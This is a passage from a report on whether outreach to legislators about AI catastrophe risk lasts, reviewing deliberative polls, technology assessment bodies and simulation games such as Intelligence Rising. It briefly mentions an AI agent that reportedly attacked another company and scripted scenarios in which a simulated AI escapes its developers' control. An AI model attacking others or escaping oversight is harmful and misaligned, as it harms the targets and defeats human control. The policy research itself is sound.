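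The more serious problem is that participants and controls already differed before the weekend. Controls were 11 points more likely to have no education beyond high school, 9 points more likely to own a home and 8 points more likely to be white. They were also 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, a bigger gap than the 0.27 points that the weekend moved participants. The control group contained 5 points more Republicans and 3 points fewer Democrats. If everyone had voted for their own party, the party difference alone would have widened Biden's lead among participants by about 8 of the 24 points that need explaining.

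To deal with this, the researchers built a statistical model of how the control group intended to vote, based on people's education, party, policy score and opinions of Trump and Biden before the weekend, and used it to predict the participants' votes. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but people in the middle of the policy scale favoured Biden more than predicted. This is fairly good evidence that something besides the measured differences affected their votes. It can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as whatever makes a person willing to travel to Dallas and discuss politics with strangers for three days.

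The engagement explanation also accounts for little of the gap. Fishkin and colleagues estimated how much of the weekend's effect passed through four channels: attention to the campaign, confidence in one's own opinions, political knowledge and the change in policy views during the weekend. Before the election, the first three were linked to voting at all but not to voting for Biden. Only the change in policy views was linked to voting for Biden, and it raised the probability of doing so by about 2 points, or about 6 points for people in the middle of the scale. Participants' support for Biden was 15 points higher than the control group's. These estimates also assume that nothing else, such as a general interest in politics, drives both the attention and the vote.

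To check whether people had exaggerated, the researchers asked them again after the election how they had voted and looked up official turnout records. The estimates stayed much the same. I find the increase in engagement believable, but I find the 28-point lead hard to attribute to one weekend, especially when the policy views that supposedly produced it had mostly returned to where they began.

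Random assignment would have avoided many of these doubts, and some later polls have used it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three online deliberative polls and describes random assignment to treatment or control, although one of the three had no control group.

Even if the civic awakening was real, it would matter less for a legislator, because it most affected people who lacked a college degree or knew little about politics. An MP already follows politics closely and presumably thinks her opinions are worth listening to. A closer equivalent would be a legislator who had ignored AI and began to read about it after a workshop. That would be a change in salience, not necessarily in her beliefs about catastrophe.

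### Follow-ups after other polls

A later America in One Room event is the best evidence that deliberation can have a lasting effect on opinions. More than 500 people discussed election reform online for about as long as a weekend, and the organisers surveyed them and a separate control group about three months later. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports, for example, that support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50 to 65 per cent and was 58 per cent at the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 49 to 72 per cent, then fell to 59. Support for random audits of ballots rose from 57 to 64 per cent and was still 64 at the follow-up.

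The summary gives the overall figure at all three times for eight questions about elections. Opinion on these moved by a total of 95 points during the event, and 60 of those points, or 63 per cent, remained after three months. That is a larger share than remained one month after a conversation with a chatbot. However, the Lab chose which findings to highlight, and it highlighted those that had lasted. It says the changes were significant compared with the control group's but gives no figures for that group, so the 63 per cent is not adjusted for changes that would have happened without the event.

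These opinions may also have lasted because most people hear little about ballot audits between elections, whereas the Dallas participants went back to ten months of argument about immigration. AI risk also used to get little attention, but it is becoming more like immigration now that AI incidents are regularly in the news and companies are lobbying hard.

A 2021 poll on climate and energy was larger, with 962 participants and 661 controls. Participants shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change, and on many issues Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines how both groups planned to vote in the 2022 congressional elections, a year later. Participants who considered climate more important were more likely to want the Democrats to control Congress, but among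 controls the importance they gave climate made hardly any difference. Nothing similar happened with crime or democracy, which the participants hadn't discussed.

This effect went in both directions. Participants who thought climate most important were 10 per cent more likely than similar controls to favour the Democrats, but those who thought it unimportant were 23 per cent less likely. The deliberation seems to have connected people's votes to their priorities without making those priorities the same. A workshop on AI risk could have a similar effect, leaving some legislators more consistently opposed to regulation.

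The Lab also convened more than 400 first-time voters in Washington in July 2024, and AI was one of their topics, according to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two follow-up surveys, before and after that year's election. Siu reports that some opinion changes persisted, including greater support for bipartisan energy policy, and that participants were more aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate social media. The abstract gives no figures, so the share of changes that persisted is unclear.

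Andersen and Hansen (2007) studied a Danish deliberative poll on the euro, held before a national referendum. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites the study as evidence that participants in such polls gain knowledge, while *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* counts it among studies of short-term effects.

| Poll | Follow-up | Control group | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 10 months | 844 people | 33% of the change in policy views, and about none after comparison with controls |
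| The same poll | About 1 year | The same people | A 28-point lead for Biden, against 4 points among controls |
| Democratic reform | About 3 months | Yes | 63% of the change on eight questions, before subtracting controls |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | About 1 year | 661 people | A link between concern about climate and voting intention |
| First-time voters, 2024 | Before and after the November election | Yes | "Some" opinion changes |

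A larger share remained after three months than after ten, but different people discussed different subjects, so the table doesn't give a rate of decay. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Fishkin, his colleagues and the laboratory he directs. They published the unwelcome result about policy views, which counts in their favour, but a follow-up by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

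### When politicians join in

Politicians rarely take part in these events as members. One exception was the Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, which the government set up to consider constitutional changes. It had a chairman, 66 randomly chosen citizens and 33 politicians, 29 from the Irish parliament and four from the Northern Ireland Assembly. At weekend meetings over 14 months, they discussed same-sex marriage, the voting age, the electoral system and other subjects. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the members voted on recommendations, by secret ballot.

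*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) mainly examines whether the politicians dominated, and it seems they did so only a little. Note-takers at the discussion tables recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians, or about 8.5 per citizen seat and 10.8 per politician seat. Citizens agreed in only 14 per cent of their survey responses that some participants had dominated. In a 2015 British experiment, by contrast, citizens who deliberated with politicians were more likely to complain of domination than those who deliberated without them.

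At eight of the weekends, members also gave their opinions in surveys on Saturday morning and again late on Sunday morning, with response rates between 57 and 75 per cent. Among answers that opposed a constitutional change on Saturday, 30 per cent had switched to support by Sunday, while only 6 per cent of supporting answers had switched the other way. Overall support rose only from 78 to 80 per cent, because far more answers began in favour. Thirty per cent of the 73 opposing answers is about 22, and 6 per cent of the 261 supporting answers is about 16, so the net gain was about six answers out of 334.

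These figures combine politicians with citizens, so they can't show whether any politician changed her mind. Farrell and colleagues report the politicians' positions before each debate, but few politicians answered.

| Support for change before the debate | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 100% of 6 | 76% of 45 |
| Lower voting age | 71% of 17 | 50% of 38 |
| Changing the electoral system | 43% of 7 | 71% of 24 |

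In a group of six or seven, one person changing her mind moves the result by about 15 points. The researchers also ran a regression on the weekend surveys, controlling for other factors, and found no significant differences.

The politicians weren't a random selection either. Parties chose their own members, and at least one party asked for volunteers. Using a survey of candidates from the 2011 election, Farrell and colleagues compared 13 politicians who joined the Convention with 69 elected politicians who didn't. The members scored 4.23 on a scale where higher numbers are more conservative, against 5.03 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A separate comparison of who attended each weekend found a stronger liberal tendency that came close to statistical significance (p = 0.058). If liberal politicians were keener to attend, their support for change would be weak evidence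 of how deliberation affects legislators in general.

Just after the Convention finished, 31 of the 52 Irish parliamentarians who had attended at some point answered a survey. They were about 9 points more likely than citizens to favour the proposed changes, after adjusting for age, sex and subject. But they were more reluctant to change the electoral system than to make other changes, and the citizens moved towards their position on it. Farrell and colleagues note that politicians have a personal stake in the system that elected them.

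That final survey came many months after the Convention's first debates. Farrell and colleagues used it to compare politicians with citizens. They could also have used it as a follow-up on the early subjects by matching each politician's answers to those from the earlier weekends. Without a control group, though, they couldn't have separated the Convention's effect from the wider change in Irish opinion on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

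The Convention did influence state action. Its recommendations led to the 2015 referendum that approved same-sex marriage, and in 2016 a new government created another assembly. Earlier citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario had excluded politicians, and the main parties ignored the referendums that followed. Involving politicians may have helped the Convention's recommendations be taken seriously. But the government had picked most of the subjects, and many of the politicians already supported change, so the Convention could have succeeded without persuading any of them. Zelizer's experiment with a state legislators' caucus did select bills for discussion at random, but it measured signatures and votes instead of opinions.

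### Deliberative polls about AI

The Stanford laboratory has run several polls on AI, on subjects far removed from human extinction. In October 2025 it held one on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on software that makes or shapes decisions about people. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The poll did not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The Lab compared participants with controls, but its description mentions no later survey. The Colorado groups were also so small that a simple comparison between them can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

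The law didn't last in the form they had discussed. Colorado passed it in 2024, but in May 2026, before it took effect, legislators voted 57 to 6 in one house and 34 to 1 in the other to weaken it and delay it until January 2027, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Opinions about a particular clause may matter for only a few months.

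In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in partnership with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess them. The Lab's account describes where opinion stood but doesn't give the size of any shifts or mention a follow-up survey.

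The forum came closest to advanced AI risk in considering whether AI agents should get approval before acting, because losing control of AI would involve systems acting without human consent. But the participants were thinking about an agent that spends their money, and someone can want a confirmation button on a banking app without believing that AI could overpower humanity.

Meta has commissioned or co-organised several other forums. One on AI wearables asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and user controls (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*). Another, on generative AI, involved about 900 people in five countries and a control group of about 1,000 (Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the Lab, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found that some opinions about AI shifted after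 deliberation and others didn't (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants in Meta's second forum, on chatbots, became more positive about AI, and that people new to AI changed most. At Harvard, the newcomers in Soares's audience also moved furthest, but towards greater worry. The two events covered different questions, and a person could consistently find chatbots useful and extinction likely. Still, the comparison suggests that newcomers' views shift a lot in whichever direction the material favours, so a newly alarmed legislator could be reassured just as quickly.

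The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence seems closer to the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes how forty randomly selected Americans met by video over eight days to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and who should be responsible for it. A group that small can write thoughtful recommendations, but it can't reliably show how far opinion moves, let alone how long the change lasts.

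A deliberative poll about catastrophic risk itself would be feasible. Its organisers could draw on the sceptics and the concerned experts from the adversarial collaboration, and ask participants for a probability of catastrophe before the poll, just after it and a year later. Agreeing on what counts as balance would be difficult because the two groups' views are so far apart.

### Why fading matters less for consultation

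Fishkin and colleagues aren't troubled that the Dallas participants returned to their old policy views. They argue that a deliberative poll exists to show what people think when they have just weighed the arguments, and that a government can treat those views as a recommendation. Afterward, memories fade, people return to their usual friends and media, and new events influence their views, but the researchers say this does not "undermine the core purpose" of the exercise.

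That is a reasonable reply for consultation. A government that asks 500 citizens about nuclear power needs their considered answer only once, much as a court needs a jury's verdict only once, even if a juror has doubts the following year. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection: people who never took part may disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. Her objection would stand even if the participants never changed their minds again.

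The reply doesn't help an outreach programme, because the people the programme briefs will later make the decisions. A legislator who accepts the case about AI catastrophe in March but has returned to her earlier view by November will vote on that earlier view. Nobody records her March opinion and passes it to the government as advice. Fishkin and colleagues concede that reversion is a problem for a more ambitious aim, a society whose citizens carry their considered views into elections. That aim is much closer to what AI risk campaigners want from a parliament.

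Campaigners could get around the problem by holding the briefing just before a decision, while most of the effect remains, although a bill usually needs support at several stages over many months. They could also pay for a balanced deliberative poll of the public on AI risk and show legislators the result. It would then matter less whether the participants kept their views, but legislators might still forget the poll, or decide that voters who hadn't spent a weekend studying AI wouldn't give them credit for acting on it.

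## Technology assessment and simulation exercises

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's consequences to inform a parliament or the public. Parliaments have relied on such studies for about fifty years, on subjects from genetic engineering to the internet. In 1987 Denmark began showing legislators the results of public deliberations on technology, and campaigners could do the same with a deliberation on AI. Several researchers have studied what politicians did with the results of technology assessments, but they mostly relied on politicians' and participants' own accounts and did not survey their beliefs before and after.

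### Expert reports for legislators

The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the bill, wanted "a system to ask the right questions and obtain correct and timely answers", according to *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*. The office's analysts worked with advisory groups of experts and interest groups, and reviewers checked each study for political bias before publication. The office spent about $31 million a year in inflation-adjusted dollars and produced 20 to 30 assessments a year, according to the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*.

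A study typically took two years, and some members of Congress and their staff complained that this was too slow for legislation. The delay would matter even more for AI. A two-year assessment begun in July 2024 would have come out in July 2026, the month when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had attacked another company, and nearly all of the assessment's research would have predated the incident.

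The office documented one case in which a single study helped the government save more than $500 million. The study affected a decision, but this is weak evidence that it changed beliefs, because members who already thought a programme was wasteful could have used the study to argue against it. The office also had to justify its budget, so it would naturally report its best cases.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Richard Sclove, who wrote a Wilson Center report on technology assessment, has suggested that the office lacked public supporters to defend it because it had never involved ordinary citizens.

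In Europe, by contrast, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network has 13 members and three associates, according to *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*. One of the best known of these bodies is the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes briefing notes of a few pages for MPs and peers. These notes are much closer in length to a campaigner's handout than to an American assessment, but they come from inside the legislature, as Zelizer's briefings did. The office also has to remain neutral, so it would probably present the sceptics' arguments alongside the warnings.

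### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament set up, added citizens to technology assessment. In a consensus conference, about 15 lay people question experts and then write a joint report for politicians and the public.

In the Wilson Center's account, the Board first picks a topic that parliament will soon have to deal with, and a steering committee with mixed views oversees the event. Staff advertise for volunteers or write to a random sample of 2,000 people, then use the 100 to 200 replies to choose a panel that roughly reflects the population and has no special knowledge of the topic. The panel spends one weekend discussing a background paper and drafting questions, and a second refining them. The Board then recruits experts to answer the questions.

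A four-day public forum follows in the parliament building. The experts speak on the first day, and the panel cross-examines them on the second. The panel then writes its report, usually 15 to 30 pages, without the experts in the room. On the last day the experts may correct factual errors but can't comment on the conclusions, and the panel presents the report to the press.

A consensus conference produces one agreed text, whereas a deliberative poll records each participant's opinions. The people a consensus conference is meant to influence mostly don't take part in it, so tracking how the 15 citizens changed their minds wouldn't show whether any member of parliament did.

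### What Danish politicians did with the reports

The usual evidence of success is a set of Danish laws. After conferences in the late 1980s, parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned food irradiation except for dry spices. The Wilson Center credits the conferences with influencing all three. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, quote almost the same sentence, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence. Goodin and Dryzek add that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, because the government might have chosen these policies anyway.

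It is reasonable to doubt that the panels influenced legislation, because the Board picked topics that were already on their way to parliament. A law that agrees with a panel's advice may only show that citizens and politicians had similar worries about gene technology.

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and commissioned a poll of the public. He asked whether the conference reports had led to parliamentary initiatives, such as new laws or guidelines, and whether they had been useful in party discussions and debates. His study covered 13 conferences, so many politicians were recalling events from years before. He concluded that public participation helps parliament to assess technology but can't replace parliament's own assessment.

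According to the Wilson Center, the members Joss interviewed were generally appreciative, and several took conference reports down from their office shelves to show him. Keeping a report for years is better evidence of lasting interest than polite remarks after a meeting, but a politician may keep a report because it supports what she already believed. Joss asked members to judge a report's usefulness after the fact, so their answers can't distinguish those who had changed their minds from those who had only found something useful to quote.

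According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a decade of sharp division between left and right also reduced demand for independent assessments, and especially for parliamentary hearings, even though members still thought highly of the Board. Politicians can value balanced advice but stop asking for it because their party has already taken a position.

Consensus conferences haven't reliably had the same influence when other countries adopted them. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that what they can achieve depends heavily on the country's political system.

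### An American panel and its audience in Congress

The first American consensus conference took place at Tufts University in April 1997. Fifteen citizens spent two weekends preparing, heard from 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement on telecommunications and the future of democracy. The project cost about $64,000. David Guston, a political scientist who attended the public sessions, had his graduate students interview 37 people by telephone seven to nine months later, including 14 of the 15 citizens and nearly all the experts and organisers. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) looked for effects on decisions, on the thinking of people in policy circles, on the experts and organisers, and on the citizens.

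Nobody he interviewed could name any effect on a public decision. Several people with ties to government thought the topic too broad and the timing wrong, since Congress had already passed a major telecommunications law in 1996. The organisers had briefed the citizens on upcoming legislation, but the citizens chose to discuss other things. Most of the organisers were trying to find out whether the method would work in America, not to change policy.

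His results on learning bear more directly on briefings.

| Who answered | Number | Learned about, or changed thinking on, telecommunications | Learned about, or changed thinking on, citizens' role in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens on the panel | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Experts, organisers and committee members | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| Congressional staff | 3 | 0 | Slight signs |
| People who replied to an email survey | 12 | 3 | 6 |

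One person close to the panel told the interviewers that it had a "tremendous impact" on informing congressional staff. The three staff members Guston's team reached had all received the final statement, but none reported learning anything about telecommunications from it, and none had passed it on beyond their own office. Three respondents are weak evidence about Congress, but the case shows how wrong an organiser can be about an audience. Groups that brief lawmakers on AI risk rely on the same kind of impression when they judge a meeting by how it felt.

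The citizens, who had done the work, learned the most. All 14 said they had followed telecommunications news since the panel, and 12 felt they understood the country's technological issues better or differently. Four had gone online for the first time, and two had enrolled in computer classes. Here too the organisers overestimated the change. One committee member had "no doubt" that the citizens felt more empowered, but only four said they felt better able to influence policy.

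The experts mostly learned that ordinary people can handle a technical subject, which many of them already believed. One committee member came away believing that nobody had shown that computers improve learning in schools, and concluded that wiring every classroom would waste money. The citizens heard the same speakers but recommended going ahead. Either they hadn't believed the claim or they valued computers for other reasons. A briefer who checks only whether the audience absorbed a fact would miss such disagreements.

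Guston had no baseline survey or control group, and he relied on people's memories of what they had learned. Many Americans were starting to use the internet in 1997, so some of the citizens would have gone online without the panel. But his follow-up, at seven to nine months, is longer than most in this field.

*Evaluating Structured Deliberations about Emerging Technologies* went further, reporting interviews with Americans nearly two years after they had taken part in discussions of new technologies. Nearly all recommended holding more consensus conferences. Their enthusiasm for the format had lasted, but they may have forgotten the arguments.

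### Effects on knowledge, opinion and action

European practitioners have tried to define influence more clearly. ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe* records that TAMI, a project that ran from 2002 to 2003, brought together assessment bodies from across Europe, including the Danish Board and the UK's parliamentary office. TAMI's members distinguished three kinds of effect. An assessment may raise knowledge, by making a politician aware of a risk or of who disagrees about it. It may form opinions, for example by putting a subject on the agenda or getting opponents to reconsider their positions. Or it may lead to action, such as a new law or research programme.

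The members also distinguished satisfaction from influence, since a politician may call a study helpful even if it made no difference to her decision. They thought studies were much more likely to affect what politicians know than what they do, because a politician acts on a finding only if it fits her existing beliefs and interests and the current political bargaining. They based their scheme on their own experience and earlier case studies and did not try to measure the effects, so it can help evaluators decide what to look for but not estimate how often each effect occurs.

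It also doesn't cover how long effects last. TAMI's members expected the main benefit to be a slow change in how politicians see a problem, with the original study blending into other sources along the way. That may well happen, but it is almost impossible to test, because a politician whose views changed slowly for other reasons would look the same.

Leonhard Hennen, who worked on TAMI, returned to the question a decade later in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* (2012). He writes that participatory exercises usually have minimal direct influence on decisions, and that expert assessments do little better. At most, they tend to give individual representatives useful background knowledge. One reason is that politicians who have to defend a position want support for it, while a balanced assessment also includes the other side's arguments and so complicates the decision.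 Hennen suggests judging assessments by whether people use them in political debate. As a practitioner, he has an interest in a lower standard, but his account of the obstacles is persuasive.

Hennen also draws on a comparison of 16 participatory exercises in Europe, which found that the attention they received depended most on how far the public debate had advanced and whether the organiser had a recognised role in advising decision makers. Exercises attracted little attention when interest groups had already fixed their positions and a decision was close. They attracted more when politicians were still looking for ideas, as they were on sustainable development in the late 1990s. Events that universities organised alone attracted little attention because universities lacked a recognised advisory role.

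Both findings fit the field experiments with legislators, in which briefings from a familiar staffer raised support and late emails from lobbyists had no detectable effect. The period Hennen describes as favourable may be ending for AI risk in Britain, where the government and many backbenchers have already taken opposite sides on a ban.

The largest claim for technology assessment is that it changed national policy. The Wilson Center treats the closure of the American office and the growth of European ones as a natural experiment, and credits European assessment with contributing to stricter chemicals regulation, more caution about genetically modified food and earlier action on climate change. But Europe and the United States differed in many other ways, including their party systems and the strength of their green movements. Countries that were more cautious about technology may also have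 been more likely to fund its assessment.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

Politicians read or listen to a technology assessment, but in a tabletop exercise they play roles and make decisions as an imagined crisis unfolds, usually over a few hours or a day. The organisers write the scenario in advance and divide the participants into teams. A facilitator describes the opening situation, the teams confer and announce what they will do, and the facilitator responds with the consequences and a new development. After several rounds, the participants drop their roles and discuss what happened.

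Intelligence Rising is a simulation exercise about advanced AI. Players lead powerful states and AI companies, and in each round they choose which technologies to develop, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate with rivals. The legislator who was new to AI risk, for example, might play the head of a company. She might intend to be careful, but move money from safety research to catch up when she learns that a competitor is ahead. She would then understand from experience why a well-meaning executive might do that, which is hard to learn from a slide.

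Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, who have run the game, published an account based on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions over four years. They describe races between players that made the simulated world less stable, international agreements that players reached but struggled to make robust, and sudden crises that changed the course of a game. These observations of play don't show what the players believed about real AI before the game, after it or a year later.

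The outcomes of a simulation exercise depend partly on its design. If the rules make hurried development dangerous, players who hurry will cause disasters, and the game will seem to show that racing is dangerous. Players' choices are more informative than the outcomes, since nobody forces them to race. But someone playing a chief executive faces no real consequences for risking a catastrophe, and may do so partly because it makes for a better game.

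### What surveys of climate simulations found

Researchers have better data on World Climate, a role-play of the United Nations climate negotiations. Teams representing groups of countries pledge emissions cuts, and the facilitator enters them into a computer model that calculates the resulting warming. The first pledges usually fall well short of the target, so the teams negotiate again. A related simulator, En-ROADS, lets people try out policies such as a carbon price and immediately see the projected temperature.

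Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues published an evaluation of World Climate in 2018, based on surveys of more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Participants knew more about climate change afterwards, felt more urgency and hope, and said they intended to do more about it. The gains were just as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, a group that tends to be sceptical of climate warnings.

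One finding from the evaluation supports the case for exercises. People whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to gain more in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge showed no such link. If that pattern is causal, making people feel a problem could strengthen their intention to act more than explaining it would. However, people eager to please the organisers would report both more urgency and stronger intentions, which would produce the same correlation. The evaluation compared people with their own earlier answers and had no randomly chosen group that heard a lecture on the same material. It therefore shows that a session changed people's answers on the day, as a talk did at Harvard, but not whether playing a role added anything.

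World Climate uses a model based on physics and decades of measurements, so a player who expects modest pledges to be enough and sees the temperature keep rising has learned something true about the climate. Nobody has a comparable model of advanced AI. When a simulated AI system escapes its developers' control in a tabletop exercise, that happens because the organisers scripted it or gave it a chance of happening.

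### When a scenario feels like evidence

Suppose the legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and then spends an afternoon in a well-run exercise that ends in one. Her estimate should stay at 5 per cent, because the organisers would have written the same ending whether the real risk was large or tiny.

People can judge a scenario more likely when it includes a plausible cause. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it, but the forecasters who read about Poland gave estimates about three times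 as high because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

An AI exercise gives players many such reasons. If a scenario needs five developments in a row, and each has a 60 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 8 per cent. A player who has watched each step follow naturally from the last may leave thinking the chance is much higher. The bias could also work in the other direction. An industry group could run an equally absorbing exercise in which AI cures diseases and regulation lets a rival country win, and legislators might leave reassured.

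Participants should still learn something from an exercise. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how likely AI systems are to become dangerous and how likely people are to fail to stop them. An exercise gives no information about the first, but it can give some about the second. Officials might discover, for example, that no minister has the power to order a data centre to shut down, which is the gap that Sobel's amendment was meant to fill. If the legislator thought there was a 10 per cent chance of dangerous AI and a 50 per cent chance that the response would fail, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 5 per cent. If the exercise convinces her that the response would fail 70 per cent of the time, her estimate should rise to 7 per cent. The change would be based on how the government's rules and officials work, which she could check afterwards.

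A vivid experience may also be easier to remember than an argument, which is the main reason to expect its effects to last, but the evidence for that is thin. The weekend in Dallas was longer and more intense than most exercises, and its effect on policy views had disappeared ten months later, though its participants discussed policies and didn't play roles. The courses that had lasting effects gave people something to use at work. An exercise might do that for a civil servant who plans for emergencies, but it would do less for a backbench MP, who will never manage one and may remember only that the exercise was frightening.

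### What happens after the exercise

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of studies that evaluated scenarios, found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy. They may contain information that officials don't need, lack the support of key people, or have little connection to the organisation that has to act. The review also found too little research on how scenarios affect policy to give much guidance on improving them.

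In October 2016 about 950 people from the British government, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the height of a severe flu pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans weren't adequate for such an emergency. The participants already accepted that a pandemic was possible, and they left with a list of specific improvements. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that much of the follow-up work was unfinished when the coronavirus arrived in 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to preparing for a no-deal Brexit.

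## How to design AI risk outreach and measure whether it lasts

A group that briefs legislators on AI risk has to decide who speaks, how often to meet, whom to approach, what to tell them and whether to ask for anything. Researchers have tested most of these choices in outreach on other topics, and some of their results conflict. The group can also test its own choices with little extra effort, because it can't brief everyone at once.

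### Who should speak

In Zelizer's study of a state legislature, a staffer's briefings raised support for bills, while an outside advocate's had no detectable effect, though the comparison was small. Academic researchers may be able to fill the staffer's role. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues) describes the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's trial in the US Congress, which randomly divided 96 offices into two groups. Offices in one group told the organisers what they needed to know about child and family policy, then met researchers with matching expertise, who did no lobbying. The other offices got publicly available research material.

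Over the next six months, 23 per cent more offices in the first group introduced bills that contained research language. Their staff also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable as a basis for specific policies or for supporting arguments in debates. Only one of the three survey results was positive, which could be luck, so the bills are better evidence.

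These offices chose their own questions, so the result applies best to offices that are already working on AI and want help, for example with a bill on chatbots.

An outside advocate may still influence legislators. In *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control*, legislators said that lobbyists were useful because nobody can know every subject, but that they checked lobbyists' facts before relying on them. Camp and colleagues describe theoretical models in which lobbyists have little influence if legislators think their goals are extreme, but may have more if legislators can verify what they say or deal with them repeatedly. Some legislators will consider a ban on superintelligence extreme, so an advocate for one should bring claims that an aide can check in ten minutes.

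The former legislators in the tobacco study were most impressed by constituents who had suffered the harm themselves. There has been no AI catastrophe, so AI campaigners have no real equivalent. The closest might be a constituent who works at an AI company and is worried by what she sees there.

### How often, and whom, to brief

Nobody has randomly varied the number of meetings on AI risk. Repeated emails from a college lobbyist had no effect, but a year of emails from researchers changed how legislators wrote about COVID-19. A longer programme for officials, described in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019), had mixed results. It offered six health agencies in Sydney a year each of workshops, expert talks and help from researchers. Participants described the workshops as interesting on 98 per cent of the feedback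 forms, and on 95 per cent they said they would probably use the information.

Staff confidence in using research rose by 1.6 points on a scale from 7 to 35. The value they placed on research rose by only 0.05 points, partly because it was already about 29. Feedback forms alone would not have shown this difference. For AI risk, a series of meetings may teach a legislator how to question a company's safety claims without making her care more about the answers. A sensible compromise is one full briefing, then a short second meeting when a bill or an incident gives her a reason to use what she learned.

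Newcomers' answers changed most at Harvard, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) suggests that approaching less experienced policymakers could be especially fruitful. But specialists may have more influence on other legislators. Lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, and change whom they follow when different colleagues become the best informed, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) found that when legislators join a committee, colleagues start to follow them on that committee's subject.

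These findings needn't conflict, because newcomers are easier to persuade and specialists are more useful once persuaded. Suppose a briefing persuades 30 per cent of newcomers, who influence nobody, and 15 per cent of specialists, who each bring along two colleagues. Then briefing 100 newcomers produces 30 supporters, and briefing 100 specialists produces 45. These numbers are invented, and newcomers become the better choice if each specialist brings along fewer than one colleague on average. Congress gives its committees more power than many parliaments do, so specialists elsewhere may influence fewer colleagues.

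### Stories, facts and a next step

In the email experiment on AI policy, stories did as well as facts at getting legislators' offices to click. Researchers at Penn State found that a story's effect depends on whose story it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use. In the first two, a story about the sender's own experience or reasons for studying the subject led more recipients to click on the fact sheet. In later trials, a story about someone else led to fewer opened emails, replies and clicks.

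The AI emails also told someone else's story, that of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, and they drew more attention than the comparison email. This is possibly in part because the comparison email only introduced the think tank, so almost any content could have done better. The Penn State emails all included a fact sheet and went to legislators already active on the subject, who perhaps didn't need a stranger's story to interest them. Both experiments measured attention rather than belief. For AI risk, it is safer to have a former AI company researcher describe what she saw than to have a campaigner tell her story.

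Like the Brazilian mayors' tax letters, the next step should be something a legislator can do alone and might need to do anyway, such as putting a question to a minister. Asking for a signature in the first meeting also makes the briefing harder to evaluate, because a legislator who has just signed has a reason to give consistent answers later. During a test, campaigners could wait to ask for a signature until after the first follow-up survey.

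### A test that a campaign could run

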